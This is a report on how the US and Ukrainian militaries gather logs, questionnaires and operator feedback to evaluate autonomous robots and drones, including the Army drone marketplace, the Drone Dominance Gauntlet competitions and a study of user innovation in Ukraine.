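Suppose the robot's log shows that its obstacle detector classified the dust as a solid wall. The planner found no way round, the rear sensor detected a clear track, and the planner selected reverse. The operator could not have seen any of this. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls this kind of recording "cognitive instrumentation". It covers the raw sensor readings, the machine's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to a decision. With it, engineers can tell a coding error from a poor algorithm, a lack of training data or a faulty sensor, all of which may look the same to someone watching the robot. It is expensive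 to build, though, and can produce more data than anyone can analyse. It may also show that a learned model misclassified dust as a wall, but not why.

The operator knows that a soldier was standing behind the robot. If the rear sensor missed the soldier, the log shows an empty track, and an engineer with only the log would see a sensible manoeuvre. Logs also leave out the crew's concerns and the orders they had received.

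Engineers can only use logs that they can get and read. The guidebook warns that manufacturers may call key data proprietary and refuse to share it with government evaluators, or may store it in their own formats because no contract set a standard. In the drone boat case, investigators can check the suspected communication fault only if they have the messages that the boat and the separate autonomy software exchanged. The Department of Defense's manual makes programme managers responsible for securing developers' data and the rights to it for test teams. It would make sense for the same contracts to cover field logs.

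### Clocks, storage and radio links

Engineers can combine logs from two devices only if they know how far apart the devices' clocks were. Suppose a robot began reversing at 14:07:32 and the operator pressed stop on a tablet two seconds later. If the tablet's clock was four seconds slow, the tablet logged the command at 14:07:30, and the robot appears to have ignored an order to stop. Many devices get the time from navigation satellites. If jamming blocks the signal, an ordinary quartz clock can drift by a second or two a day.

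The devices can measure the difference by exchanging messages. The tablet sends one at time t1, the robot receives it at t2 and replies at t3, and the tablet receives the reply at t4, each by its own clock. The robot's clock is then ahead of the tablet's by:

((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

With readings of 30.0, 34.2, 34.3 and 30.5 seconds, the robot's clock is 4.0 seconds ahead. The formula assumes messages take equally long in both directions. If they don't, the error is at most half the total travel time, or 0.2 seconds here, which is small enough to show that the stop came after the reversal.

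Video takes up most of the storage. If the robot has four cameras that each produce 5 megabits of compressed video per second, an hour of driving fills 9 gigabytes. That fits on a cheap memory card but would take 80 hours to send over a 250-kilobit radio link. A list of events, such as commands, mode changes and detected obstacles, might take up only a few megabytes. Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, chose to log events instead of taking readings at a fixed rate, mainly because the file was easier to analyse. As a result, the log doesn't record what happened between events.

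A common compromise is to record everything in a loop that overwrites the oldest data, and to keep the minute around a trigger such as a collision or a stop command. For the robot, that minute takes about 150 megabytes. But designers can only set triggers for events they have thought of, so the operator also needs a button to mark a moment as odd. The recorder should also keep some random minutes of ordinary driving, so that engineers can find out how often the detector harmlessly mistakes dust for a wall.

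The enemy can locate a robot by its transmissions, so even with a fast link, a unit may prefer to keep the robot silent and copy its data when it returns. If the robot is destroyed before then, the log is lost.

### Structured debriefs

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training. A leader takes the group through what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and how to do better. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for a single person who is judging an AI system. The method has seven steps:

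1. A facilitator explains the rules of the assessment.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. The assessor states what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches, then describes what did happen.
5. The assessor suggests why, with the help of the AI's own explanation.
6. The assessor decides whether to trust the AI with such decisions and what to change.
7. At the end, the assessor draws general lessons.

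Steps three to six repeat throughout the session. The third step is valuable because the assessor commits to an expectation before knowing the outcome. A unit can't do this after an event, but it can pause a replay just before the robot reverses and ask a second operator what the robot should do.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the method on 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. They watched an AI agent lose a simplified StarCraft II game and looked for faults in its reasoning, using a diagram of the moves it had considered and the results it had predicted. The diagram contained ten faults, such as a prediction that a damaged base would regain health, which the game doesn't allow. The faults had arisen naturally, though the researchers exaggerated some to make them easier to see. The participants were split into two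 groups with the same diagram, but only one group worked through the structured questions.

| | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems reported | 13 | 6 |
| Average share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Average precision of the reports | 18% | 12% |

On average, the first group found about three times as many faults. The paper describes them as "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. They also spent longer on the task and had to finish each part of the diagram before moving on, so some of the benefit may come from making people look harder. That benefit would still matter in a debrief, which is partly meant to make people look harder.

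The low absolute figures are a bigger concern for military use. Even with the method, people missed three-quarters of the faults in sessions of about two hours, and most of their reports did not identify a new fault. A unit that adopts the method should expect more good reports and more bad ones. Soldiers would also need some display of the machine's reasoning, which many fielded systems lack. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, in *Why did my AI agent lose?*, have since worked on extending the method to agents in more complex environments.

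Whether a debrief needs elaborate replay tools is less clear. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), 66 people supervised two simulated ground robots that drove themselves and sometimes requested help. After a first run, some participants reviewed a replay with coloured outlines showing what each robot's autonomy was doing, some watched a plain screen recording, and the rest only heard a spoken account. Performance rose in the second run, with no significant difference between the groups. Scores on questions about the robots' situation rose by an average of 19 per cent with the outlined replay and 20 per cent with the spoken account alone.

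The paper's abstract nevertheless credits the replay with a larger improvement in awareness. That claim seems to be based on the participants who started below average, and even among them the difference was not statistically significant. Every participant had some kind of review, so practice alone might explain the gains. The experiment measured what operators learned, and engineers looking for a cause may learn much more from a replay. But a unit without the software has no reason to delay its debriefs.

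Language models can make it easier to ask questions about logs. Gu and colleagues built a tool for teams of people and AI agents in the game Minecraft. It combines the event log with video from the human's view, the machine's view and overhead, and lets people ask GPT-4 what the agent did. They cite an earlier study in which a model's explanations of robot logs were clear but not consistently accurate. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but someone should still check each explanation against the log before it goes into a report, because people can easily accept a clear explanation that is wrong.

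The interviewer should ask about particular occasions, whatever tools are used. McDermott and colleagues point out that experienced people often describe their work vaguely to avoid boring the listener, and suggest questions such as "Can you tell me about a time when ...?" They also recommend writing down each question with its answer, so that engineers can compare what different operators said. In 2018 they advised thinking twice about audio recording because transcription takes so long, but that advice is now dated.

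### Workload, usability and trust questionnaires

Questionnaires take little effort to run and give numbers that designers can compare between versions. The best-known measure of workload is NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes weighting each by how much that factor contributed to the workload.

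NASA-TLX works well for comparing how tiring two interfaces are for the same job. It works less well for supervisory control, where a low score could mean that the machine is helping or that the operator has stopped paying attention. A single rating for a whole shift can also hide the "one minute of panic" that worried Patriot's commanders. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, participants using the structured method spent significantly more time than the others but did not report significantly more time pressure. Fourteen of the 65 participants did not complete the questionnaire.

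The System Usability Scale has ten statements, five favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and five unfavourable. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. To get a score, researchers subtract 1 from each favourable rating, subtract each unfavourable rating from 5, add up the results and multiply by 2.5. An operator who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one gives the system 75 out of 100. The score isn't a percentage, and it doesn't identify specific faults, such as a badly placed button.

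The ten statements also don't cover whether the operator would notice the machine making a mistake. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) make the related criticism that traditional usability guidelines give only limited support for detecting events, making sense of them and coordinating with a machine. The Patriot display that showed a Tornado as a missile could still have been very easy to use.

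Many researchers measure trust with a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, including "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs" and "The system is reliable". The scale measures how much people trust a machine but not whether they should. The Patriot crews of 2003 would probably have given their system high scores, even though it mistook friendly aircraft for missiles.

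To find out whether operators' trust is justified, designers have to compare it with the operators' behaviour. They can count how often operators overrode the machine when it was right, and how often operators let it continue when it was wrong. In its manual, the Department of Defense asks testers to evaluate something similar, namely whether users can predict a system's actions and can recognise and react to unexpected ones. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* describes a simulated gunnery exercise in which researchers combined crews' own ratings with data on their behaviour, performance, communication and physiology. Mezzacappa (2025), in *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, outlines Army research that began with interviews, surveys and observation around a table and went on to a live-fire event with drones. Most units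 could count overrides in the field, though few could measure heart rates.

### Machines that do not come back

All these methods work best when the machine returns. Suppose a unit sends out 100 drones that each navigate to an area on their own. Sixty come back with logs, six of which show a navigation failure. The other 40 are lost without a record.

The estimate of 10 per cent, from six failures in 60 sorties, leaves out the 40 missing drones. The true rate for all 100 sorties could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if the enemy shot down all 40 while they were navigating correctly, to 46 per cent, if all 40 got lost. If q is the share of missing drones whose navigation failed, the true rate is (6 + 40q) / 100.

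| Share of lost drones whose navigation failed | True failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 10%, as among those that returned | 10% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 26% |
| All | 46% |

The 10 per cent estimate is correct only if the lost drones failed as often as the others. This is unlikely, because a drone with broken navigation is less likely to return. The true rate is therefore probably above 10 per cent, unless the enemy shot down most of the missing drones before they had much time to fail.

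Flying more sorties doesn't narrow the range. If the unit flies 1,000 and the proportions stay the same, the range is still 6 to 46 per cent, because its width is the share of drones without a record. Even a little information about the lost drones helps more. Suppose video from other drones and short status messages show that 25 of the 40 were navigating correctly when the enemy hit them. That leaves 15 unknown, and the range shrinks to between 6 and 21 per cent. Operators can also fill in the minimum record for a lost drone with its last known position, its mode and any jamming they noticed.

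Missing records can also make a bad update look good. Suppose the unit installs new software and flies another 100 sorties. 50 drones return, and two of their logs show a navigation failure. The failure rate in the logs has dropped from 10 per cent to 4, but the unit has lost ten more drones than before, and the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. An engineer who receives only the logs would think the update had worked, so the unit should always include the number of drones launched and the number lost.

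## Official ways of collecting operators' reports

The US armed forces have several official routes through which an operator can report an incident, such as a robot reversing towards a soldier. The routes differ in how quickly a report reaches the designers, how much detail it includes, whose experience it represents and whether anyone has to reply.

### Reports from units

The most formal route is the deficiency report, used to tell the programme office that equipment doesn't work as required. An operator or mechanic fills in a standard form, a screening office checks it, and the office responsible for the item has to investigate and reply. Faults that could kill someone, destroy major equipment or stop a unit from fighting go into Category I, which has priority. All other faults go into Category II.

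The duty to answer makes this process effective, but only for problems that count as deficiencies. If a robot mistakes dust for a wall but passed all its contract tests, and the contract doesn't mention dust, an engineer could truthfully reply that the robot works as designed and close the report. The process also suits parts that crack or leak, because the unit can send the broken part back as evidence. When the fault is in a learned model, the engineers need the robot's log instead.

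Because the robot nearly hit someone, the operator could also file a safety report. Safety investigators can look beyond the machine to the crew's training and orders, and the services generally promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. But the services grade accidents by injury and cost, and the grade largely determines how much they investigate. A small attack drone costs about $5,000. If one turns back towards its own side and crashes harmlessly in a field, the accident will probably get a low grade, although the designers would badly want to know about it.

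Operators can record almost anything in a lessons-learned database, including a useful trick or a problem that doesn't violate any requirement. The Joint Lessons Learned Information System collects observations from all the services, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, turns soldiers' experience into handbooks and bulletins. But nobody has to respond to a database entry, and a manufacturer's engineers may not have access to it. These databases mainly help other units. A lesson such as "don't use the robot in dust" may keep soldiers safe while making the fault look less urgent, because fewer people will run into it.

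### Trials and experimental units

Soldier trials collect experience before a design is final or the Army has chosen what to buy. In June 2026 the Army invited the makers of more than a dozen reconnaissance drones to a fly-off in Alabama and picked five companies for the next stage, according to *Army Executes Next-Generation Platoon-Level Short Range Reconnaissance Fly-Off* (Winkler, 2026). The officer in charge of the product praised soldiers' "invaluable feedback", but the Army's account doesn't include what the soldiers said or whether it affected the choice.

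Experimental units work with developers for longer. Major General Steven Marks, who runs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, told senators in March 2026 that its engineers worked "side by side with operators" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). At Edwards Air Force Base, the Experimental Test Force hosts events where teams can design, build and fly a small drone in one day. One aim is "rapid user feedback" (Casem, *Newest sUAS technology demonstrated at Game of Drones 26-2*, 2026). The company at Fort Polk that tested the leader-follower trucks had a similar job.

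In a drone experiment, an engineer who watches an operator struggle can ask why, change something and let the operator try again the same afternoon. Written forms are slower and give less detail. But the people who join these experiments are often unusually good with drones, and they have the manufacturer's staff beside them when something goes wrong. An ordinary squad at night may be unable to use a menu that these operators found easy.

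Operators at these events also raise problems that manufacturers can't solve. After one military drone competition, they asked for better education of senior leaders and for cheap drones that they could lose "without fear of punitive action", according to a memo that Task & Purpose reported. The second request still matters to designers, because soldiers who expect punishment for losing a drone will avoid flying it in difficult conditions, and designers won't learn how it behaves there.

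The table gives a rough comparison of these routes, together with the star ratings that the Army introduced in 2026.

| Route | Speed | Depth | Whose experience | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency report | Fast for urgent faults, often slow for others | Good on a single fault | Any unit that files one | Yes, from the responsible office |
| Safety report | Fast warning, slow investigation | Very good after serious accidents, thin for most near misses | Any unit, but mainly those that had accidents | Usually to commanders, not always to the person who reported |
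| Lessons database | Weeks or months | Uneven, often without logs | Broad | None |
| Soldier trial | Days, once the trial begins | Good on ease of use, poor on rare faults | Soldiers chosen for the trial | Depends on the trial |
| Experimental unit | Hours or days | Very good | A few skilled enthusiasts | Informal |
| Star rating | Almost immediate | Very thin | Buyers who bother to rate | None announced |

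The robot's operator should probably file both a safety report, because the event was dangerous, and a deficiency report, because someone is required to respond to it.

### User agreements and yearly value assessments

The US Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (DoD Instruction 5000.87, 2020) requires programme offices to seek out users instead of waiting for complaints. It covers custom software that the department pays to have developed, including software inside weapons.

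Before a programme can move from planning to building, a senior official must approve several documents, including a user agreement. In this agreement, the programme manager and the sponsor, who represents the units that need the software, commit to how users will take part in development and who can make decisions for them. An agreement for the water-carrying robot might commit a platoon to lending two operators for two days a month, and let one of its sergeants decide which faults the engineers tackle first. The platoon's commander would have accepted the lost time in advance, which would remove one of the usual reasons for keeping soldiers away from developers.

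The second duty is a value assessment, which the sponsor and users must carry out at least once a year once the software is in use. They judge whether the improvements came in time and were worth the money. The programme manager and the official who oversees the programme use this assessment when making decisions, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*. Programmes must also deliver new capabilities at least once a year, so users who are unhappy with a function have some chance of seeing it change.

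A value assessment is a poor way to find dangerous faults. If a robot saves a platoon hundreds of hours of carrying water but nearly runs somebody over twice a year, users might reasonably judge it well worth the money. Enforcement also looks weak. Programmes send data to the Department of Defense twice a year, but the department states that it will use them to monitor the pathway, not to oversee individual programmes.

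These duties were still in place in mid-2026, although the Pentagon reorganised much of its buying in 2025 and 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *User Agreement*, part of the official guidance for programme staff, was still based on the 2020 instruction in June, as was the university's guidance on value assessments in July. The Pentagon's procurement guidance, *PGI 227.7200 Scope of subpart*, also still listed the instruction in July. The reforms may have widened the instruction's reach, since a 2025 directive from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred one for new software.

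The bigger weakness of these duties is that they cover only custom software. When a unit buys a drone with the manufacturer's autonomy software already installed, there is probably neither a user agreement nor a value assessment. The Pentagon now buys tens of thousands of drones in roughly this way, through an online marketplace and a series of competitions. The marketplace and the competition series each have their own method of collecting operators' opinions.

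### The Army's drone marketplace

The Army opened its marketplace for drones on 24 March 2026. Units can compare systems, order them and give direct feedback through the site, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army launches online marketplace to revolutionize drone acquisition* (2026). It works in a few steps:

1. A manufacturer answers an open call and enters its product.
2. The Army tests and approves the product.
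3. A unit orders it and uses it.
4. Users rate it from one to five stars.
5. The manufacturer receives the feedback, and other buyers can take the rating into account.

Colonel Danielle Medaglia, who heads the Army's drone office, said that feedback would reach manufacturers almost immediately. Breaking Defense's *Army's digital marketplace for drones is officially open* (2026) reports that the marketplace opened with 30 systems, all from her office's existing programmes. The Army also wanted to list drones that soldiers in the 101st Airborne and 25th Infantry Divisions had designed.

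By August the marketplace had made more than $750 million in sales. It had moved to a Pentagon-wide site that also sold counter-drone equipment, and pages for land and sea systems were planned. The Army was adding larger drones, payloads and software, and buyers could sort products by rating, according to Winkler (2026), in *Drone Marketplace goes live, expands functionality*.

Ratings give manufacturers a commercial reason to listen to operators, because a drone with two stars will presumably sell worse than one with four. They are much less useful to engineers, because a star rating doesn't identify the software version, the mode or the number of flights. The expansion makes ratings harder to interpret, since a unit may now fit one company's software to another company's drone. If the software causes a crash and the unit gives the drone one star, the drone's manufacturer may get the blame.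 An old rating can also describe software that the manufacturer has since replaced.

The Army's announcements describe an overall star rating but mention no rating question about autonomous behaviour. The features that Winkler lists for sorting products include price, range and endurance but not autonomy. This omission is strange because the shop's drones vary widely in autonomy. It would help a lot to ask buyers which automatic functions they used and whether the drone did anything by itself that they did not expect. If most buyers said they had used no automatic functions, the manufacturer would learn that they were avoiding functions it had probably worked hard on.

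### How much a few ratings are worth

Suppose four users give Drone A five stars each, while 60 users give Drone B an average of 4.4. Sorting by average puts Drone A first, although its four users may all come from the same platoon.

A common correction is to treat every product as if it had started with some ordinary ratings. If the site adds m imaginary ratings with an average of p to n real ratings with an average of r, the adjusted score is:

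(m × p + n × r) / (m + n)

With ten imaginary ratings of 3.5 added to each, Drone A scores (35 + 20) / 14 = 3.93 and Drone B scores (35 + 264) / 70 = 4.27, so Drone B now comes first. Drone A would need 11 perfect ratings in total to overtake it.

| | Real ratings | Plain average | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5.0 | 3.93 |
| Drone B | 60 | 4.4 | 4.27 |

Which drone ranks higher depends on how many imaginary ratings the site adds. With three, the two drones tie at 4.36, and with fewer, Drone A stays ahead. A sensible approach is to base the starting average on what products usually get, and to choose the number of imaginary ratings by checking how well early ratings predict later ones. The Army has not announced whether it makes any such correction.

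The formula corrects for small numbers of ratings but not for who chose to rate. If all 60 users of Drone B learned to fly it on the same excellent course, a unit without that course can learn little from their ratings. The average can also hide the reports that designers need most. Drone B would average 4.4 stars if 24 users gave it five and 36 gave it four, but also if 51 gave it five and nine gave it one. In the second case, the drone may work well until it loses its satellite signal and then fly off in the wrong direction, so engineers should read the nine bad reviews first.

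### Gauntlet I

Marketplace users fly different missions with different training, so their ratings are hard to compare. The Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion effort to buy small attack drones, deals with this by holding competitions, called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the competing drones on the same missions.

Gauntlet I ran for about two weeks at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. Operators steered most of the drones remotely, using the view from the drone's camera, though some drones could guide themselves onto a target at the end of the flight. Travis Metz, the programme manager, told senators that 25 companies and about 100 military operators took part, though news reports name 26 companies. Operators got two hours of training on each system, according to Breaking Defense's *Drone Dominance* (2026). Metz later put the number of operators at roughly 60, according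 to Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, but the two figures may count different groups.

In one mission, operators had to send a drone 10 kilometres to a target. The organisers hadn't planned for pine trees along the route to block radio signals, but found it useful that they did. In another mission, operators flew through a built-up area and into a building to hit a target one room inside. The companies' own pilots flew an optional test with live munitions for extra points, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. After each mission, operators answered questions about the drone, including whether they would take it into battle.

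Accounts differ on who scored the tests. Metz told senators that military operators had "executed and scored" them, whereas Inside Unmanned Systems reports that operators judged usability and separate evaluators scored strike accuracy, setup time and the time needed to find the target. The official documents fit the second account better. *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the programme's website listed "military operator evaluation", mission results and production capacity as separate parts of the score. The official request to companies for the next round, *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (S2MARTS, 2026), also separates operators' feedback from mission performance and production. Neither document identifies who measured mission performance. Other soldiers may well have done so, in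 which case Metz's statement was imprecise rather than false.

Operators' opinions alone didn't decide the ranking. They rated Napatree's drone highest, but it finished third overall. Skycutter, a British company, won with 99.3 points, although operators ranked its drone third. Skycutter flew a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which kept the control link working where radio signals were unreliable. Neros came second with 87.5 points. Eleven companies won orders.

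Metz said that answers to the question about taking the drone into battle correlated with every other piece of data. This may be because soldiers can sum up a drone's strengths accurately in a single answer. But people who like a product also tend to rate all its features highly, so some of the agreement may come from a general impression. Even an accurate yes or no doesn't identify what an engineer should fix.

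The programme kept the training short because it wanted drones that ordinary soldiers could learn quickly. Officials accepted that a capable but difficult drone might score below a simpler one. In two hours operators can find a confusing menu, but they are unlikely to discover how an automatic function behaves in unusual conditions. They are also unlikely to begin trusting it too much, which took the Patriot crews far longer.

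Each drone also made few flights. Zoldi gives a total of roughly 800 sorties, or about 32 for each of 25 systems if the organisers divided them evenly. If a drone hit its target on 19 of 32 sorties, its true success rate could plausibly be between 42 and 75 per cent. Weather and differences between operators added more noise. The companies in sixth to eleventh place all scored between 70 and 72.9 points, so luck could easily have changed their order. Officials acknowledged this kind of limit, calling the ranking a "snapshot" of how the invited companies had performed.

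Manufacturers learned from the operators. Performance Drone Works, which missed the leaderboard, said that watching soldiers use its drone after brief training had taught it most about how to prepare them. The company worked on guiding the operator through each stage, from pairing the drone with its controller to the final attack, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*. Companies apparently wanted more feedback, and sooner. After taking their comments, the programme promised them faster feedback and gave operators more training time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* (2026).

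### What Gauntlet II changed and found

Gauntlet II took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer 2026. It had separate competitions for attacks at 5 to 20 kilometres and for close combat in places such as buildings and tunnels. Companies first had to pass a qualifying event in which their own pilots flew the drones. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, counted 49 companies with 79 systems there (*Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, 2026). Those that passed had to deliver 120 drones on time before soldiers flew them.

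S2MARTS described several changes that should have made the soldiers' experience more realistic. Training grew from two hours to about three days. The plan called for jamming of radio links and satellite navigation, and for missions that companies didn't know in advance. Company staff could not expect to speak to operators during the missions, so operators went without the help that soldiers in experimental units often get. Operators gave structured feedback on setting up and flying the drone, its military usefulness and how easy it was to carry.

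The organisers also encouraged autonomy without requiring it. They expected manually flown drones to do worse than drones that could lock onto a target, find their own way or continue after losing contact. The score accounted for operators' mental workload, but the published list of feedback topics doesn't include whether an automatic function behaved as the operator expected. A drone that usually hits the right target but occasionally locks onto the wrong one could therefore score very well, and the organisers would need good records of each mission to notice the errors.

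According to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026), soldiers flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drone models from 19 companies. That is an average of about 81 sorties per model, more than twice as many as before. If a drone succeeded on 48 of 81 sorties, its true success rate would plausibly be between 48 and 69 per cent, a range that is still wide but much more useful.

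Officials reported that all 11 long-range models reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of drones in Gauntlet I reached 10. The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks, because companies could now enter a drone built only for distance, and the qualifier had removed any that couldn't fly 10 kilometres. It is also unclear whether each model reached 15 kilometres reliably or just once.

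Perennial Autonomy won the long-range competition, and Neros won the close-combat one and came third at long range. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial, according to Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*. Neros's winning drone can fly itself to a target that the operator has selected. The company credits "real warfighter feedback" for part of its success, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

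The ranking changed a good deal between the two rounds. Skycutter fell from first place to fourth at long range and missed the close-combat leaderboard. XTEND and Vector, which had won nothing in Gauntlet I, came third and fourth in close combat. Some companies had presumably improved their drones, but the missions had changed too, so the rankings don't show how much operators' feedback contributed. Napatree, the operators' favourite in Gauntlet I, had distributed drones associated with Perennial, so the Gauntlet II long-range winner probably came from the same family. This mildly supports the operators' judgement.

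Experience from ordinary units could hardly have influenced Gauntlet II, because many of the drones from the first round had not arrived. In late August, the programme's tracker showed 22,320 drones on order, well short of the 30,000 announced, and 13,440 delivered, some of which were still awaiting inspection (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). The main cause of the delay seems to have been a shortage of parts from outside China.

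Senator Jeanne Shaheen told Metz that six months between rounds of the competition was far too slow when Ukrainian manufacturers were changing their drones every two weeks. Before Gauntlet I, West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, had told the Senate that winning companies would work with frontline testing units and make changes in weekly or monthly cycles. To support this, the programme's third phase is due to include a longer-lasting test site, where companies can try their drones against jamming and adapt them within weeks. The fourth phase is meant to favour companies that can respond to operators' feedback while keeping their production lines running. Companies had until 13 October 2026 to apply for the third phase, according to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, and the Pentagon expects to begin it in spring 2027.

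## Direct contact between units and manufacturers in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone crews can often message the engineers who made their drone instead of filing forms. This works very well for crews who know the right people but much less well for others, so the Ukrainian state has been adding channels that any unit can use.

People steer most of these drones remotely, while software handles some tasks, such as holding a lock on a target or changing the radio channel. Captain Markiian Yatsyniak of the 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment said in spring 2026 that human operators still make the final decisions and that any manufacturer advertising a fully autonomous drone is lying, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian troops lay out what defense companies get wrong—and right*. That may well be true of the drones the regiment has tried, but it is hard to reconcile with reports of Ukrainian drones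 that choose their own targets.

### Messages, workshops and liaisons

Berthelsen and Hartmann (2026) report in *User Innovation in Military Drone Development* that soldiers all along the front write to manufacturers on Signal and Telegram, and use the same apps to swap tips with other units. Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler (2026) found in *Speed and Risk* that operators and technicians also use closed Discord groups and ask AI language models for help setting up equipment. A message takes a minute to write and can include a video. But the manufacturer has no duty to answer, and nobody counts how many other crews have had the same problem.

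Many problems never reach manufacturers because units solve them themselves. Drone battalions often have a workshop of ten to twelve specialists who repair, test and modify drones. If the enemy starts jamming a frequency, the workshop can sometimes switch the drones to another within hours, but the manufacturer may keep shipping drones set to the jammed frequency.

Some companies also send staff to work with frontline units. Others, such as the interceptor drone maker Wild Hornets, run courses for the pilots who will fly their products. Instructors can see which steps confuse people, and the pilots leave knowing whom to contact when something goes wrong.

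Some firms have operators on their own staff. Fevzi Ametov, the founder of drone.ua, was serving as a soldier while helping to run it. Lika Volovych, a veteran, heads "battle support" at NOCTIS and argues that manufacturers should finish their drones so that crews don't have to resolder and reconfigure them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Військові мають воювати, а не доробляти дрони за виробників*. Former operators can often tell what a short, angry message from the front is about, so the engineers have much less to guess.

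A few large units employ a technology liaison to deal with companies. Mykyta Puz does this for the Azov Corps. One company offered him a fast, reusable interceptor drone with a large wingspan. He pointed out that it would look like a Shahed, the Russian attack drone, on radar, so Ukrainian air defences would shoot it down. The company could have tested the drone for months without discovering this, because the problem was how other people's equipment would classify it. The Tornado crew died in 2003 because of a similar confusion.

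Puz told Euromaidan Press that the best sign of a good company is its openness to feedback, "good or bad". Puz and Yatsyniak give companies roughly three to five months to show that an idea works in combat. The founder of TAF Industries, a large drone manufacturer, says Ukrainian firms make changes every week. Schwennesen and colleagues put the average cycle at six months, but they base this on a single manufacturer of uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles. These figures can all be right, since adjusting a setting takes much less time than proving a new product. None of them comes from a count of complaints and fixes, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical crew waits for a fix.

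A company can also listen carefully and still end up with a product its users no longer need. LB.ua's *Від проблеми до гіпотези. Що перевірити перед розробкою defence-tech продукту* (2026) describes a team that began as volunteers making something soldiers needed. By the third year of the full-scale invasion, the product had little room left to grow. Users' praise had accurately reflected their needs at the time, but those needs had changed. An accelerator for young companies discussed the problem with the founders and military experts and suggested a different product. By October 2026 the team was testing early versions with soldiers.

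### Berthelsen and Hartmann's study

Berthelsen and Hartmann examined what role users play in Ukraine's drone innovation and how those users can innovate on such a large scale. A Swedish government agency that studies economic growth published their work in March 2026. They wrote mainly for people who make industrial policy or buy military equipment.

User innovation theory, closely associated with the economist Eric von Hippel, distinguishes producers, who innovate to sell the result, from users, who innovate to use it. The theory gives special importance to "lead users", who run into a need before most other people do and have a lot to gain from meeting it. A pilot who faces a new kind of jammer is an example. The pilot's knowledge of the problem is difficult to pass on, because much of it concerns circumstances that an engineer in a factory has never experienced. Companies therefore need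 "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognise useful knowledge from outside and apply it.

Soldiers innovate in other armies too, but they often hide it. In an earlier study that Hartmann co-wrote, researchers found 51 inventions by soldiers in one company-sized unit and 19 in another. Soldiers who reveal an unauthorised modification may get into trouble, so good ideas spread slowly and designers don't hear about them.

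For the Ukrainian study, Berthelsen and Hartmann searched nine Western news outlets, including the *Financial Times* and *The New York Times*, for articles from January 2022 to July 2025 that contained both "Ukraine" and "drone". They picked out the most relevant by hand and added reports from Ukrainian ministries, companies and think tanks, academic papers and specialist blogs. They looked for patterns, compared these with the theory, and checked the resulting ideas against the rest of the material. They did no fieldwork.

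They found that frontline users had been central to drone innovation. Soldiers modified drones, combined standard parts in new ways and, above all, invented new ways of using them. For example, crews began ramming Russian reconnaissance drones with small drones of their own, and only later did developers start designing drones specially for interception. Berthelsen and Hartmann identify five conditions that made this possible:

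1. The armed forces tolerated experiments and let units do things differently from one another.
2. People with technical skills, many of them from Ukraine's software industry, volunteered or were drafted and then worked with drones.
3. The armed forces concentrated these people in leading drone units.
4. Users shared their problems and inventions with companies that could absorb them.
5. Companies specialised in ways that helped users to innovate.

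The specialised companies fall into four groups. Some mass-produce standard parts or simple drones, and others make drones that users can easily adapt. A third group makes add-ons that are too difficult for soldiers to build, such as protection against jamming. The rest turn tactics soldiers invented into products, as happened with interceptors.

Berthelsen and Hartmann call the overall arrangement a "tight loop" between users and producers. Users find a problem and try a solution, companies improve and mass-produce it, and users then modify the product again. In one standard account of how industries develop, users do most of the innovating at first and producers take over once the technology stabilizes. In Ukraine, users dominated only briefly before companies joined them, and the two have innovated together since.

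Berthelsen and Hartmann warn that their evidence may be biased. Journalists in Ukraine work where the authorities control information, and the armed forces have a strong incentive to show them successful units. Western outlets are also generally sympathetic to Ukraine. The two researchers compared sources and preferred reports made close to the events, but accept that this doesn't solve the problem.

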